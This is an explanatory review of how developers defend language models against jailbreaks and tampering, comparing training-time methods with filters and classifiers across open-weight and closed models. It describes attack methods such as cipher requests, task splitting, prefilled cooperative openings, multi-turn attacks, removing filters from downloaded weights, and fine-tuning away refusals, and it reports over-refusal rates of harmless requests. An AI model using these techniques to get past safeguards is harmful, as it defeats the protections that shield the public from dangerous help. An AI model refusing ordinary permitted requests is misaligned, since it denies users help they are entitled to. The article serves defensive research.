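# Jailbreak defences for open-weight and closed API models: what must be trained in and what can run at inference

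## What is a jailbreak, and who is in a position to defend against one?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its developer trained it or set it up to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. It works through the text a user sends and leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers have two broad kinds of defence. Training-time defences change the data or method used to train the model, which puts the safeguard inside the model. Inference-time defences, such as a filter that checks each request or a rule about who may open an account, act while the model is answering. Who has a copy of the model largely determines which defences a company can use and whether they work.

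### How developers build a model and put it into use

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that set how strongly each unit of a neural network affects the next. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 116.8 billion weights for the larger of two models the company released for download. The weights fit in a file of about 61 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Anyone with such a file can run the model and change it.

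The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes how a developer produces a model's weights. The developer first collects and cleans text, and can remove harmful material at this stage. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not been trained in how to treat a request. In post-training, the developer uses example answers and human ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. People other than the developer can also do it, for instance to adapt a model to medical notes.

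Inference is running the trained model. The network turns the text of a request into a series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce a reply one short piece of text at a time. The weights do not change during inference.

Most companies that build on a model use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers and receive replies. They never hold the model's weights. Outsiders can use a closed API model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through an API or the provider's own apps. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

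### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and tampering

Gandalf, an online game described in *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), provides a harmless example of a jailbreak. Players try to get a language model to reveal a password in its system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's builder places ahead of the user's text. At one level, those instructions tell the model to keep the password secret, and a simple program also blocks any message containing certain strings of characters. A player asks for the password in reverse. The model outputs the reversed word, which matches none of the blocked strings, and the player reads it backwards. The model did not treat the oddly phrased request as the forbidden one, and the filter checked only for a spelling that the player could avoid.

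Jailbreaks listed by Bengio and colleagues include writing requests in cipher, using languages that are rare in the training data, and splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. Many leading models now resist most of the published versions, but attackers keep finding new ones.

Some developers concentrate on the narrower threat of universal jailbreaks, because a single forbidden answer may do little damage. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. This in effect gives the user a model without safeguards. The paper focuses on non-experts who want to make a chemical or biological weapon. They need help with many separate steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one,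 so a jailbreak that works once, or yields only textbook generalities, is of limited use to them.

Tampering is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker changes the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, or alters its activations as it runs, until the safeguards fail. The attacker doesn't need clever wording but does need far more access than a chat window gives.

### Four parties and what each can touch

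Four kinds of organisation may want to stop jailbreaks. The first two are developers that train models, one closed and the other open-weight. The third downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers as a service for others. The fourth is a customer of a closed API, such as a bank whose support assistant sends every question to a provider's model.

| Party | Pretraining data | Post-training | Fine-tuning | Activations | Input and output text | User accounts |
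|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes, and decides whether customers may | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | Yes, but so can anyone else | Only where it runs the model itself | Only where it runs the model itself | Only on its own service |
| Company hosting an open-weight model | No | Can only add to the developer's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
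| Customer of a closed API | No | No | Only if the provider offers it | No | Yes, inside its own application | Its own users only |

The host had no say in what the model learned, but it holds the weights and can do nearly everything on its own servers that a closed developer does at inference. The API customer has the least control. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies of prompt attacks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that outside wrappers can protect a hosted model without access to its weights, whereas safety training and detectors that read a model's internal state need signals or control that a wrapper lacks. The makers of the game Gandalf, for example, built it on OpenAI's models and defended it with instructions in the system prompt, checks for forbidden strings, and a second call to the same model asking whether the user was acting suspiciously.

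Fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models as well as open-weight ones if the provider offers it to customers. Some providers do this through the API, where the customer supplies training examples and the provider does the training and keeps the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. The provider of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning jobs or stop offering them, but a developer can't monitor or prevent fine-tuning of a model that others have downloaded.

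### Training for open models, filters for closed ones?

A common shorthand assigns training-time defences to open-weight models and filters to closed ones. It is wrong about both.

Closed developers train safeguards in as well. OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data of its downloadable gpt-oss models with filters it had already built for GPT-4o, a closed model. Closed developers also add safeguards around the trained model, because training alone leaves gaps. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested safety classifiers, separate models that read requests and replies and flag harmful ones. On jailbreak attempts held back from the classifiers' training, the model refused 14% by itself and over 95% with the classifiers in place. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later added activation probes, small classifiers that read the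 guarded model's activations instead of its text, which only a party that runs the model can do.

Open-weight developers can publish a filter along with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tools very valuable to release but trivial for the holder of the model to disable. A filter is a second program between the user and the model. On a provider's server, every request passes through it because the provider controls the software. Someone who has downloaded the weights chooses the software, so they need no skill in attacking models to delete the line that calls the filter or load the weights into a program that never had one. They can remove activation probes in the same way, and account rules can't be enforced when the user is also the operator.

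A refusal trained into the weights comes with every copy of the model. To get past it, the holder must find a prompt that avoids it or tamper with the model. However, Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards.

OpenAI's gpt-oss release follows this division. The effects of data filtering and refusal training come with the weights, but OpenAI warns that developers and businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It called the release document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems.

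*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups by how much control each requires over the place where the model runs: removing dangerous capabilities, training the model to refuse, monitoring and filtering it in use, and restricting who has access. It treats the last two as unavailable for open-weight models. That is true when someone runs a private copy, but the operator of a hosted service can still use both, because it controls the text and the accounts.

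### The prompter and the holder of the weights

Whether a defence works therefore depends on what the adversary can access. An adversary with black-box access can only send prompts to a model on someone else's server and see its replies and refusals. They can reword a prompt and try again, but they risk losing their account. An adversary with white-box access has the weights, so they can switch off every external check, fine-tune the model, and experiment for as long as they like with nobody watching. Security researchers use the term grey-box access for cases in between, where a service also reveals a few internal signals, such as the probabilities of candidate words.

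White-box access even helps with ordinary prompting, because an attacker can use the model's internal calculations to search for wording that jailbreaks it. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

When a company hosts an open-weight model on its server, attackers using that service can only send prompts, and the company can run the same checks around the model that a closed developer uses. But attackers can also get their own copies of the weights, which the developer cannot recall.

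DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that both publishes its weights and runs its own service, has measured how much its service's filter reduces unsafe answers to jailbreaks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model of that name, compares the model alone with the same model behind the filter. The filter checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges the reply against written safety standards, and the service withdraws replies that fail. DeepSeek tested both setups by randomly pairing 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English with jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. The model gave unsafe answers in 85.9% of cases without the filter and 4.3% with it.

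The bare model's result applies to anyone who downloads R1 and runs it unmodified, and to the public users of a hosting company that adds no filter. DeepSeek advises hosting companies to build one. The 4.3% deserves more caution because DeepSeek tested its own product with ready-made templates. An adaptive attack, one adjusted to this filter, would probably do better. For instance, a message that contains none of the keywords never reaches the second model.

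### Attack success, false positives and computing cost

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} Y(s)$$

Here *S* is the set of harmful requests in the test, and *Y*(*s*) is 1 if a judge, usually another language model, labels the reply to request *s* harmful and 0 if not. Hong and colleagues stress that the result depends on the combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, so two studies can report different rates for the same attack and both be correct.

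A low attack success rate can also make a model look safer than it is. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks on 11 models and looked for requests that a model answered harmfully when asked plainly but not after an attack had rewritten them. This happened in 20.3% of cases on the models they ran with white-box access and 4.2% on the models they reached by API. Some of the rewritten requests had become too hard for the model to follow.

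The rate also treats each attempt separately, while real attackers keep trying. Pfister and colleagues prefer to measure the attacker failure rate, which is the share of attackers who fail on every attempt in a session.

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Developers often estimate the rate from refusals on real traffic, nearly all of which they presume to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues brought the rate down to 0.05%. Refusals on a test made up of risky questions don't measure how often a safeguard blocks ordinary users. DeepSeek's filter, for example, raised rejections of jailbreak attempts from 1.9% to 87.3%, which is not an estimate of its false positives. Safeguards can also affect ordinary users without refusing their requests. In Gandalf, strict instructions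 in the system prompt made the model's answers to harmless questions shorter, even when the model blocked nothing.

Computing overhead is the extra computation a defence adds to answering a request. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7%, which whoever runs the model must supply on every request. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the overhead by screening all traffic with a lightweight activation probe and passing only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This system needed about a fortieth of the computation of their first design, in which one large classifier read everything.

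Developers must trade these quantities off against one another. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. A larger classifier may distinguish the two better, but it costs more to run. Pfister and colleagues write the developer's aim as maximising (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*, where *Q* measures security, *R* measures usefulness to legitimate users, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on usefulness. An application that blocks every message is perfectly secure but useless. Anthropic's first classifiers erred towards blocking too much. They withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but refused substantially more requests than the next version.

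## How does post-training make a model harder to jailbreak by prompt?

In post-training, developers adjust a base model's weights until it refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones usefully. They need access to the weights to compute gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the model's error on a training example. Anyone with a copy of the weights has this access, while customers of a closed API mostly have to accept the provider's training. Once finished, the training adds almost no computation to answering a request, unless the model has learned to write out its reasoning first.

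### Refusal training on examples and preferences

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights to make each refusal more probable. Some versions also make a harmful answer to the same request less probable. The dataset also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained on too many refusals starts refusing ordinary requests.

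Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which one they would prefer. The model under training then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can give high scores for refusing harmful requests and low scores for refusing harmless ones. Human labelling is the main expense.

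Refusal training works better against plain requests than against attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on requests from a public set of harmful tasks. The model complied with 12.4% of them when asked plainly, and with 44.5% when an automated search added a string of text chosen to break down the refusal. Training a model to be more cautious can also make it refuse harmless requests. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from the same year, refused 20.6% of 500 non-toxic requests that people had sent to a chatbot, while Llama refused 2.2%.

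### Ranking the system prompt above the user

Many applications put their safety rules in the system prompt, but these are little use if the model gives equal weight to a user who tells it to ignore them. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often did this, and trained OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its instructions.

Other language models produced the data used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some examples taught it to follow compatible instructions. In these, a request such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish was split between the system prompt and the user's message, and the model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. Other examples taught it to resist conflicting instructions. In these, the user tries to get the model to break a rule in the system prompt, and the model learned to answer as if it had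 never seen the user's instruction, or to refuse if there was no other way to proceed.

A later OpenAI project gives the ranking an exact form. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the replies a model may give as follows:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model considers the sources of instructions in order of priority: system, developer, user, and then tools such as web search. *B*₀ is the set of all possible replies, *C*ᵢ is the set that would satisfy source *i*, and *B*ᵢ is the set still allowed once the model has considered that source. ∩ denotes the replies that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set. Suppose the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, some replies satisfy both instructions and the model should give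 one of those. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's instruction.

Wallace and colleagues compared their model with one that had the same training apart from the hierarchy data. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, even though they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training. The hierarchy cannot fully explain this second gain, because the test put the jailbreaks in the system message. The training may have made the model more resistant to manipulative text in general. That would fit the main drawback they found, that the model more often refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Its general capabilities held up. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without the training, worked much less well.

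Newer models differ widely in how well they have learned the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on pairs of opposing instructions. In some tests, one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In others, both were in the user's message. Three models, including Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave an instruction more weight when it came from the system prompt, while two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B gave it less. When the user's message resembled a jailbreak, the two Llama models almost never followed the system prompt.

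The strongest models do far better. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), GPT 5.4 kept to the system prompt in 99.2% of cases where the user openly challenged a rule, and in 97.0% where the user set an ordinary-looking task that would break a rule without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.5% and 89.2%. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, scored 96.8% and 92.5%, so developers of open-weight models can also do this kind of training well. All three models did worse on the indirect requests, probably because a model must first notice that the task would break a rule.

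### Reasoning over a written policy before answering

In refusal training, a model has to infer the developer's rules from examples. In RLHF, the people or models that label the answers use the written policy, but the model being trained is never given it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a model the text of the policy and train it to reason about that text before it answers.

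OpenAI starts with a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before its answer) trained only to be helpful. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt, gives the model a request, and records the reasoning and the answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the policy from the recorded prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The model now has to produce reasoning that refers to a policy it can't see, so it learns the policy's content and how to apply it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's answers.

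In one published example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for help hiding a payment from the police. The model decodes the request, identifies what seems to be an attempt to trick it, retrieves the rule about assisting wrongdoing, and refuses. A model that answers immediately can't work through these steps first.

OpenAI reported that o1, trained in this way, outperformed GPT-4o and other leading models on jailbreak tests and refused fewer harmless requests. The method requires a capable reasoning model but no human-written reasoning or answers. The model has to generate its reasoning every time someone uses it.

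Outside researchers have adapted the method to open-weight models. *STAR-1* (2025) is one example. Its team wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They matched these policies to 41,000 requests, had a reasoning model write the reasoning and answers, and selected about 1,000 examples for training.

A model does not always benefit from training on another model's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six open-weight "student" models on reasoning from various "teachers". A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Learning from a very small teacher, with 1.5 billion weights, lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's scores on general tests by 48–57%.

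The students also kept some of their old behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. In the unsafe answers, the student's activations were closer to those of the same model before its safety training. Choosing the answer whose activations were furthest from the old model's cut attack success by 28–35% on three tests. But this requires generating eight answers per request, and it lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge.

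*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can fail when reasoning about rules. The model may overlook or misstate an instruction, or it may read every instruction correctly but misjudge which has priority. It may also reach the right decision in its reasoning and then write a reply that departs from it. More reasoning might help with the first two failures, but it is less clear why it would help with the third.

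### Adversarial training on generated attacks

A developer can also search for the prompts that defeat the current version of a model and train on those. This is adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Its objective combines an attacker's problem with a defender's:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(\alpha_{\delta_i}(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

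Here θ is the model's weights, and *M*_θ is the model with those weights. Each *x*ᵢ is a harmful request, and each *y*ᵢ is the refusal the developer wants. The function α is an attack that alters the request, and δᵢ is the part the attacker can adjust, such as added words. The loss 𝓛 is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability. The inner maximisation searches for the version of each request that the model is least likely to refuse. The outer minimisation then changes the weights so that the model refuses that version too. The sum is over all the training requests.

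The inner search for attacks is hard for text because a word can't change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can. The attacker therefore can't simply follow the gradient and has to try many substitutions. The developer has to repeat the search as the model improves.

R2D2 is an early version of Mistral-7B adversarially trained against an automated search for text to add to a request. Zou and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 88.7% against an ordinary refusal-trained Mistral. Protection against other attacks was much weaker. When a second language model wrote and revised the prompts, the attack succeeded 59.9% of the time against R2D2 and 69.5% against the ordinary model. R2D2 also refused 10.6% of harmless requests, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary model. It scored lower on chat quality too, at 6.00 out of 10 compared with 7.60, but it started from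 a version of Mistral with less post-training, which may explain part of that difference.

Guo and colleagues trained a model against attacks written by another language model. Each training task has a rule in a high-priority message, such as that the reply must never contain a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. The attacker, a model without safeguards, writes a lower-priority message, sees whether it made the defending model break the rule, and can revise it within a fixed number of tries. The defending model then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that obey the rule. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks get harder during training because it revises them against an improving defender. To discourage needless refusals, they also included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing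 them as a failure.

Applying this training to GPT-5-Mini raised the share of replies that kept to the rules from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's own safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though the training tasks contained no conventional jailbreaks, which a simple program can't grade. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, but the model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style also fell.

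### Perturbing activations instead of words

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over words by attacking the activations inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the network into two parts. The first part, *f*, turns the request into activations, and the second, *g*, turns the activations into a reply. With the perturbation written as a simple addition, their objective is:

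$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big)$$

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The request *x*ᵢ, refusal *y*ᵢ, weights θ and loss 𝓛 are as before. Now δᵢ is a perturbation, a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the activations, and ỹᵢ is a harmful answer to the request. The second line finds the perturbation δᵢ* that makes the harmful answer most probable, and the first line trains the model to refuse despite it. ‖δᵢ‖₂ is the length of the perturbation. The limit ε keeps it small, because an attacker who could change the activations without limit could make the model produce anything.

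Activations are continuous values, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly. They also represent text more abstractly than words do, so one perturbation may stand in for many differently worded prompts, including some that nobody has thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four layers spread through the network.

One experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct combined latent training with a similar technique that perturbs the numbers representing the input words. When an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue, the combined training cut the attack's success rate from 48.8% to 6.8%, while ordinary refusal training on the same data cut it only to 13.5%. Prompts revised by a second language model succeeded 3.3% of the time after the combined training and 14.3% after refusal training. The model with combined training still answered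 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The latent method's clearest improvement over R2D2 was that it needed much less computation. On Llama 2, R2D2 needed about 6,600 times as much computation as refusal training, and the latent method needed nine times as much. The latent method ran on a single GPU in less than 12 hours. The researchers could still jailbreak their best models by hand, although they found it relatively difficult.

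### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues trained a model to disrupt its own output when its activations start to resemble those that normally accompany harmful text, a method they called a circuit breaker. The training doesn't use attacks. It targets harmful answers because they have more in common with each other than the countless ways people can ask for them.

The method compares two copies of the model. The original stays fixed, and the other changes during training. One loss applies to harmful text and the other to harmless text:

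$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{r_{\text{new}}(x_s) \cdot r_{\text{orig}}(x_s)}{\|r_{\text{new}}(x_s)\|\,\|r_{\text{orig}}(x_s)\|}\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \|r_{\text{new}}(x_r) - r_{\text{orig}}(x_r)\|_2$$

Here *x*ₛ is a harmful text and *x*ᵣ a harmless one. The original model's activations are *r*_orig, and those of the copy being trained are *r*_new. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

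Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a harmful sentence produces the activation (3, 4) in the original model and (4, 3) in the new one. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, and so is the loss. Training might then turn the new activation to (4, −3). The sum is now 12 − 12 = 0, so the vectors are at right angles and the loss is zero. Turning the new activation further, to (−3, −4), would give a similarity of −1, but ReLU changes negative values to zero, so the loss would stay the same.

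For harmless text, the second loss measures the Euclidean distance between the original and new activations. If the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (6, 8), the direction is the same, so the cosine similarity is 1. But the distance is 5, so the loss reflects a change that cosine similarity does not.

The total loss is *c*ₛ𝓛ₛ + *c*ᵣ𝓛ᵣ, where the two weights change during training. At the start all the weight is on disrupting harmful text, and by the end the two losses count equally. A model that already refuses a harmful request never produces the activations that training is meant to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. Training took 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

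| | Mistral-7B, refusal training | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, refusal training | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Complies after automated search for added text | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Complies when another model revises the prompt | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Complies when the attacker writes the opening words | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
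| Refuses harmless requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Chat quality, out of 10 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

These results all come from Zou and colleagues. Averaged over their ten tests, Mistral with circuit breakers complied with 9.8% of harmful requests, against 31.7% for the adversarially trained R2D2. R2D2 did slightly better on two of the ten, including the automated search it was trained against. Circuit breakers had a negligible effect on chat quality, but Llama's refusals of harmless requests nearly tripled, though from a low level. When the researchers trained on one category of harm and tested on another, protection depended largely on how similar the two were. They did not test conversations longer than a single exchange.

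Circuit breakers block some attacks much better than others. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested them on Mistral and Llama against 13 attacks. On Llama, they cut the success rate by 100% for requests in cipher and by about 90% for an attack that uses the model's internal calculations. The reduction was 24% for an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation and 29% for one that presents the request as a programming task. On Mistral, it was 23% for an attack that splits a request into innocent-looking parts. Circuit breakers had the lowest overhead of the five defences, adding no extra text and about a fifth of a second of delay, and they slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary problems.

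### Why a trained refusal can still fail

Refusal training learns from a sample of requests, adversarial training from a sample of attacks, and circuit breakers from a sample of harmful answers. An attacker can look for something outside these samples. Xu and colleagues think this is why long conversations are so effective at jailbreaking models. Safety datasets consist mostly of short, single exchanges, so a model's safety training barely covers what happens well into a long dialogue.

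The other difficulty is that the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a range of research suggesting that fine-tuning suppresses unwanted abilities without removing them. Refusal-trained Llama complied with 12.4% of plain requests, but with 84.9% of the same requests when an attacker had written a cooperative opening for its reply. The opening gave the model no new knowledge of chemistry. A model generates each word based on the words before it, so a refusal is unlikely to follow a cooperative opening. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can write the opening of its reply, and in 2024 some closed APIs allowed this too.

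*How Alignment Routes* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along separate directions in their activations. Something in the network has to connect the two, so a jailbreak could succeed by disrupting that connection even if the model has correctly represented the request as harmful. An activation probe may still detect the harmfulness in such a case. Keeping the harmful knowledge out of the model would address the problem at its source, but that is mainly done in pretraining. Someone who holds the weights can also try to fine-tune the refusal away.

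### How far training alone protects recent models

Xu and colleagues also ran their 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained with deliberative alignment, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 16.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed at 23.2% and 23.6%. Newer models were not always safer, as the open-weight Qwen3-235B from 2025 had a rate of 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023. Even against o1-mini, an attack that hides the request inside another task succeeded 68.5% of the time.

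Xu and colleagues attribute the better results largely to deliberative reasoning and extensive adversarial testing. That is plausible, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of training. They list guardrails among the protections of o1-mini, Claude and Gemini, and an outsider using an API can't tell whether the model refused or a filter intervened. Testing models without their filters suggests less benefit from training. In such tests, DeepSeek's R1 and the model on which Anthropic tested its classifiers both failed to refuse most jailbreak attempts.

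Newer models obey the system prompt better, as the scores of GPT 5.4 and the retrained GPT-5-Mini show. Those tests mostly measure whether a model keeps to a stated rule, which is easier to check than whether it would give useful help with a weapon. A small failure rate also matters more when an attacker can keep trying. GPT 5.4 broke the system prompt's rules on 3% of the indirect requests in *IH-Benchmark*. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an attacker a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may fail however often a user repeats them, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal.

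## Can a model be kept from learning dangerous material at all?

A model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker can extract it by finding the right prompt or retraining the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker who gets past its refusal will get only a vague or wrong answer.

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, and removing it afterwards is hard. Whether a model learns dangerous material is therefore decided almost entirely by whoever assembles the pretraining data. The usual technique is data filtering, which means removing text about a dangerous subject from the data before training. Open-weight and closed developers can both do this, and every copy of the weights has the same gap in knowledge.

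### Filtering biology out of the training data

The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. They wanted to see whether a model could lack knowledge related to biological weapons but otherwise be normal.

The *Deep Ignorance* filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten, stayed in. The rest went to a text classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which judged whether each document was about the target subject or only shared its vocabulary. According to EleutherAI's blog post, the program searched for about 6,000 terms and the filter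 covered more than 400 million documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model, because the word search needed little computation and the classifier read only the flagged documents.

The strong version of the filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. Both versions deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

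Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To reach that total, the filtered models trained twice on some of the text left after filtering.

The team used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models had learned. It is a public set of four-choice questions on subjects such as viral vectors and the genetic engineering of viruses. The questions are a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, but some are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

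The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breakers lowered them further. The team found no loss in unrelated knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

Filtering had its clearest advantage when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of text over roughly 10,000 steps. Safeguards added in post-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, while the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

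Ten thousand training steps is many more than earlier safeguards withstood, but an attacker can easily run that many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and continuing it would have cost little. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

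### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was included. A search tool would have the same effect, because it puts documents into the prompt.

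O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the user needs one fact from one abstract, but less so when a capable model can find dozens of papers, work out which ones matter and explain them to a beginner.

Circuit breakers helped with this weakness. They disrupt the activations that accompany harmful text, wherever the information came from, and models with them resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Adding them to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts with 16 worked examples and to attacks on its activations. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents. Anyone with the weights can do both, so the combination mainly protects a downloaded model against people who can't or won't fine-tune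 it.

The team also tried teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

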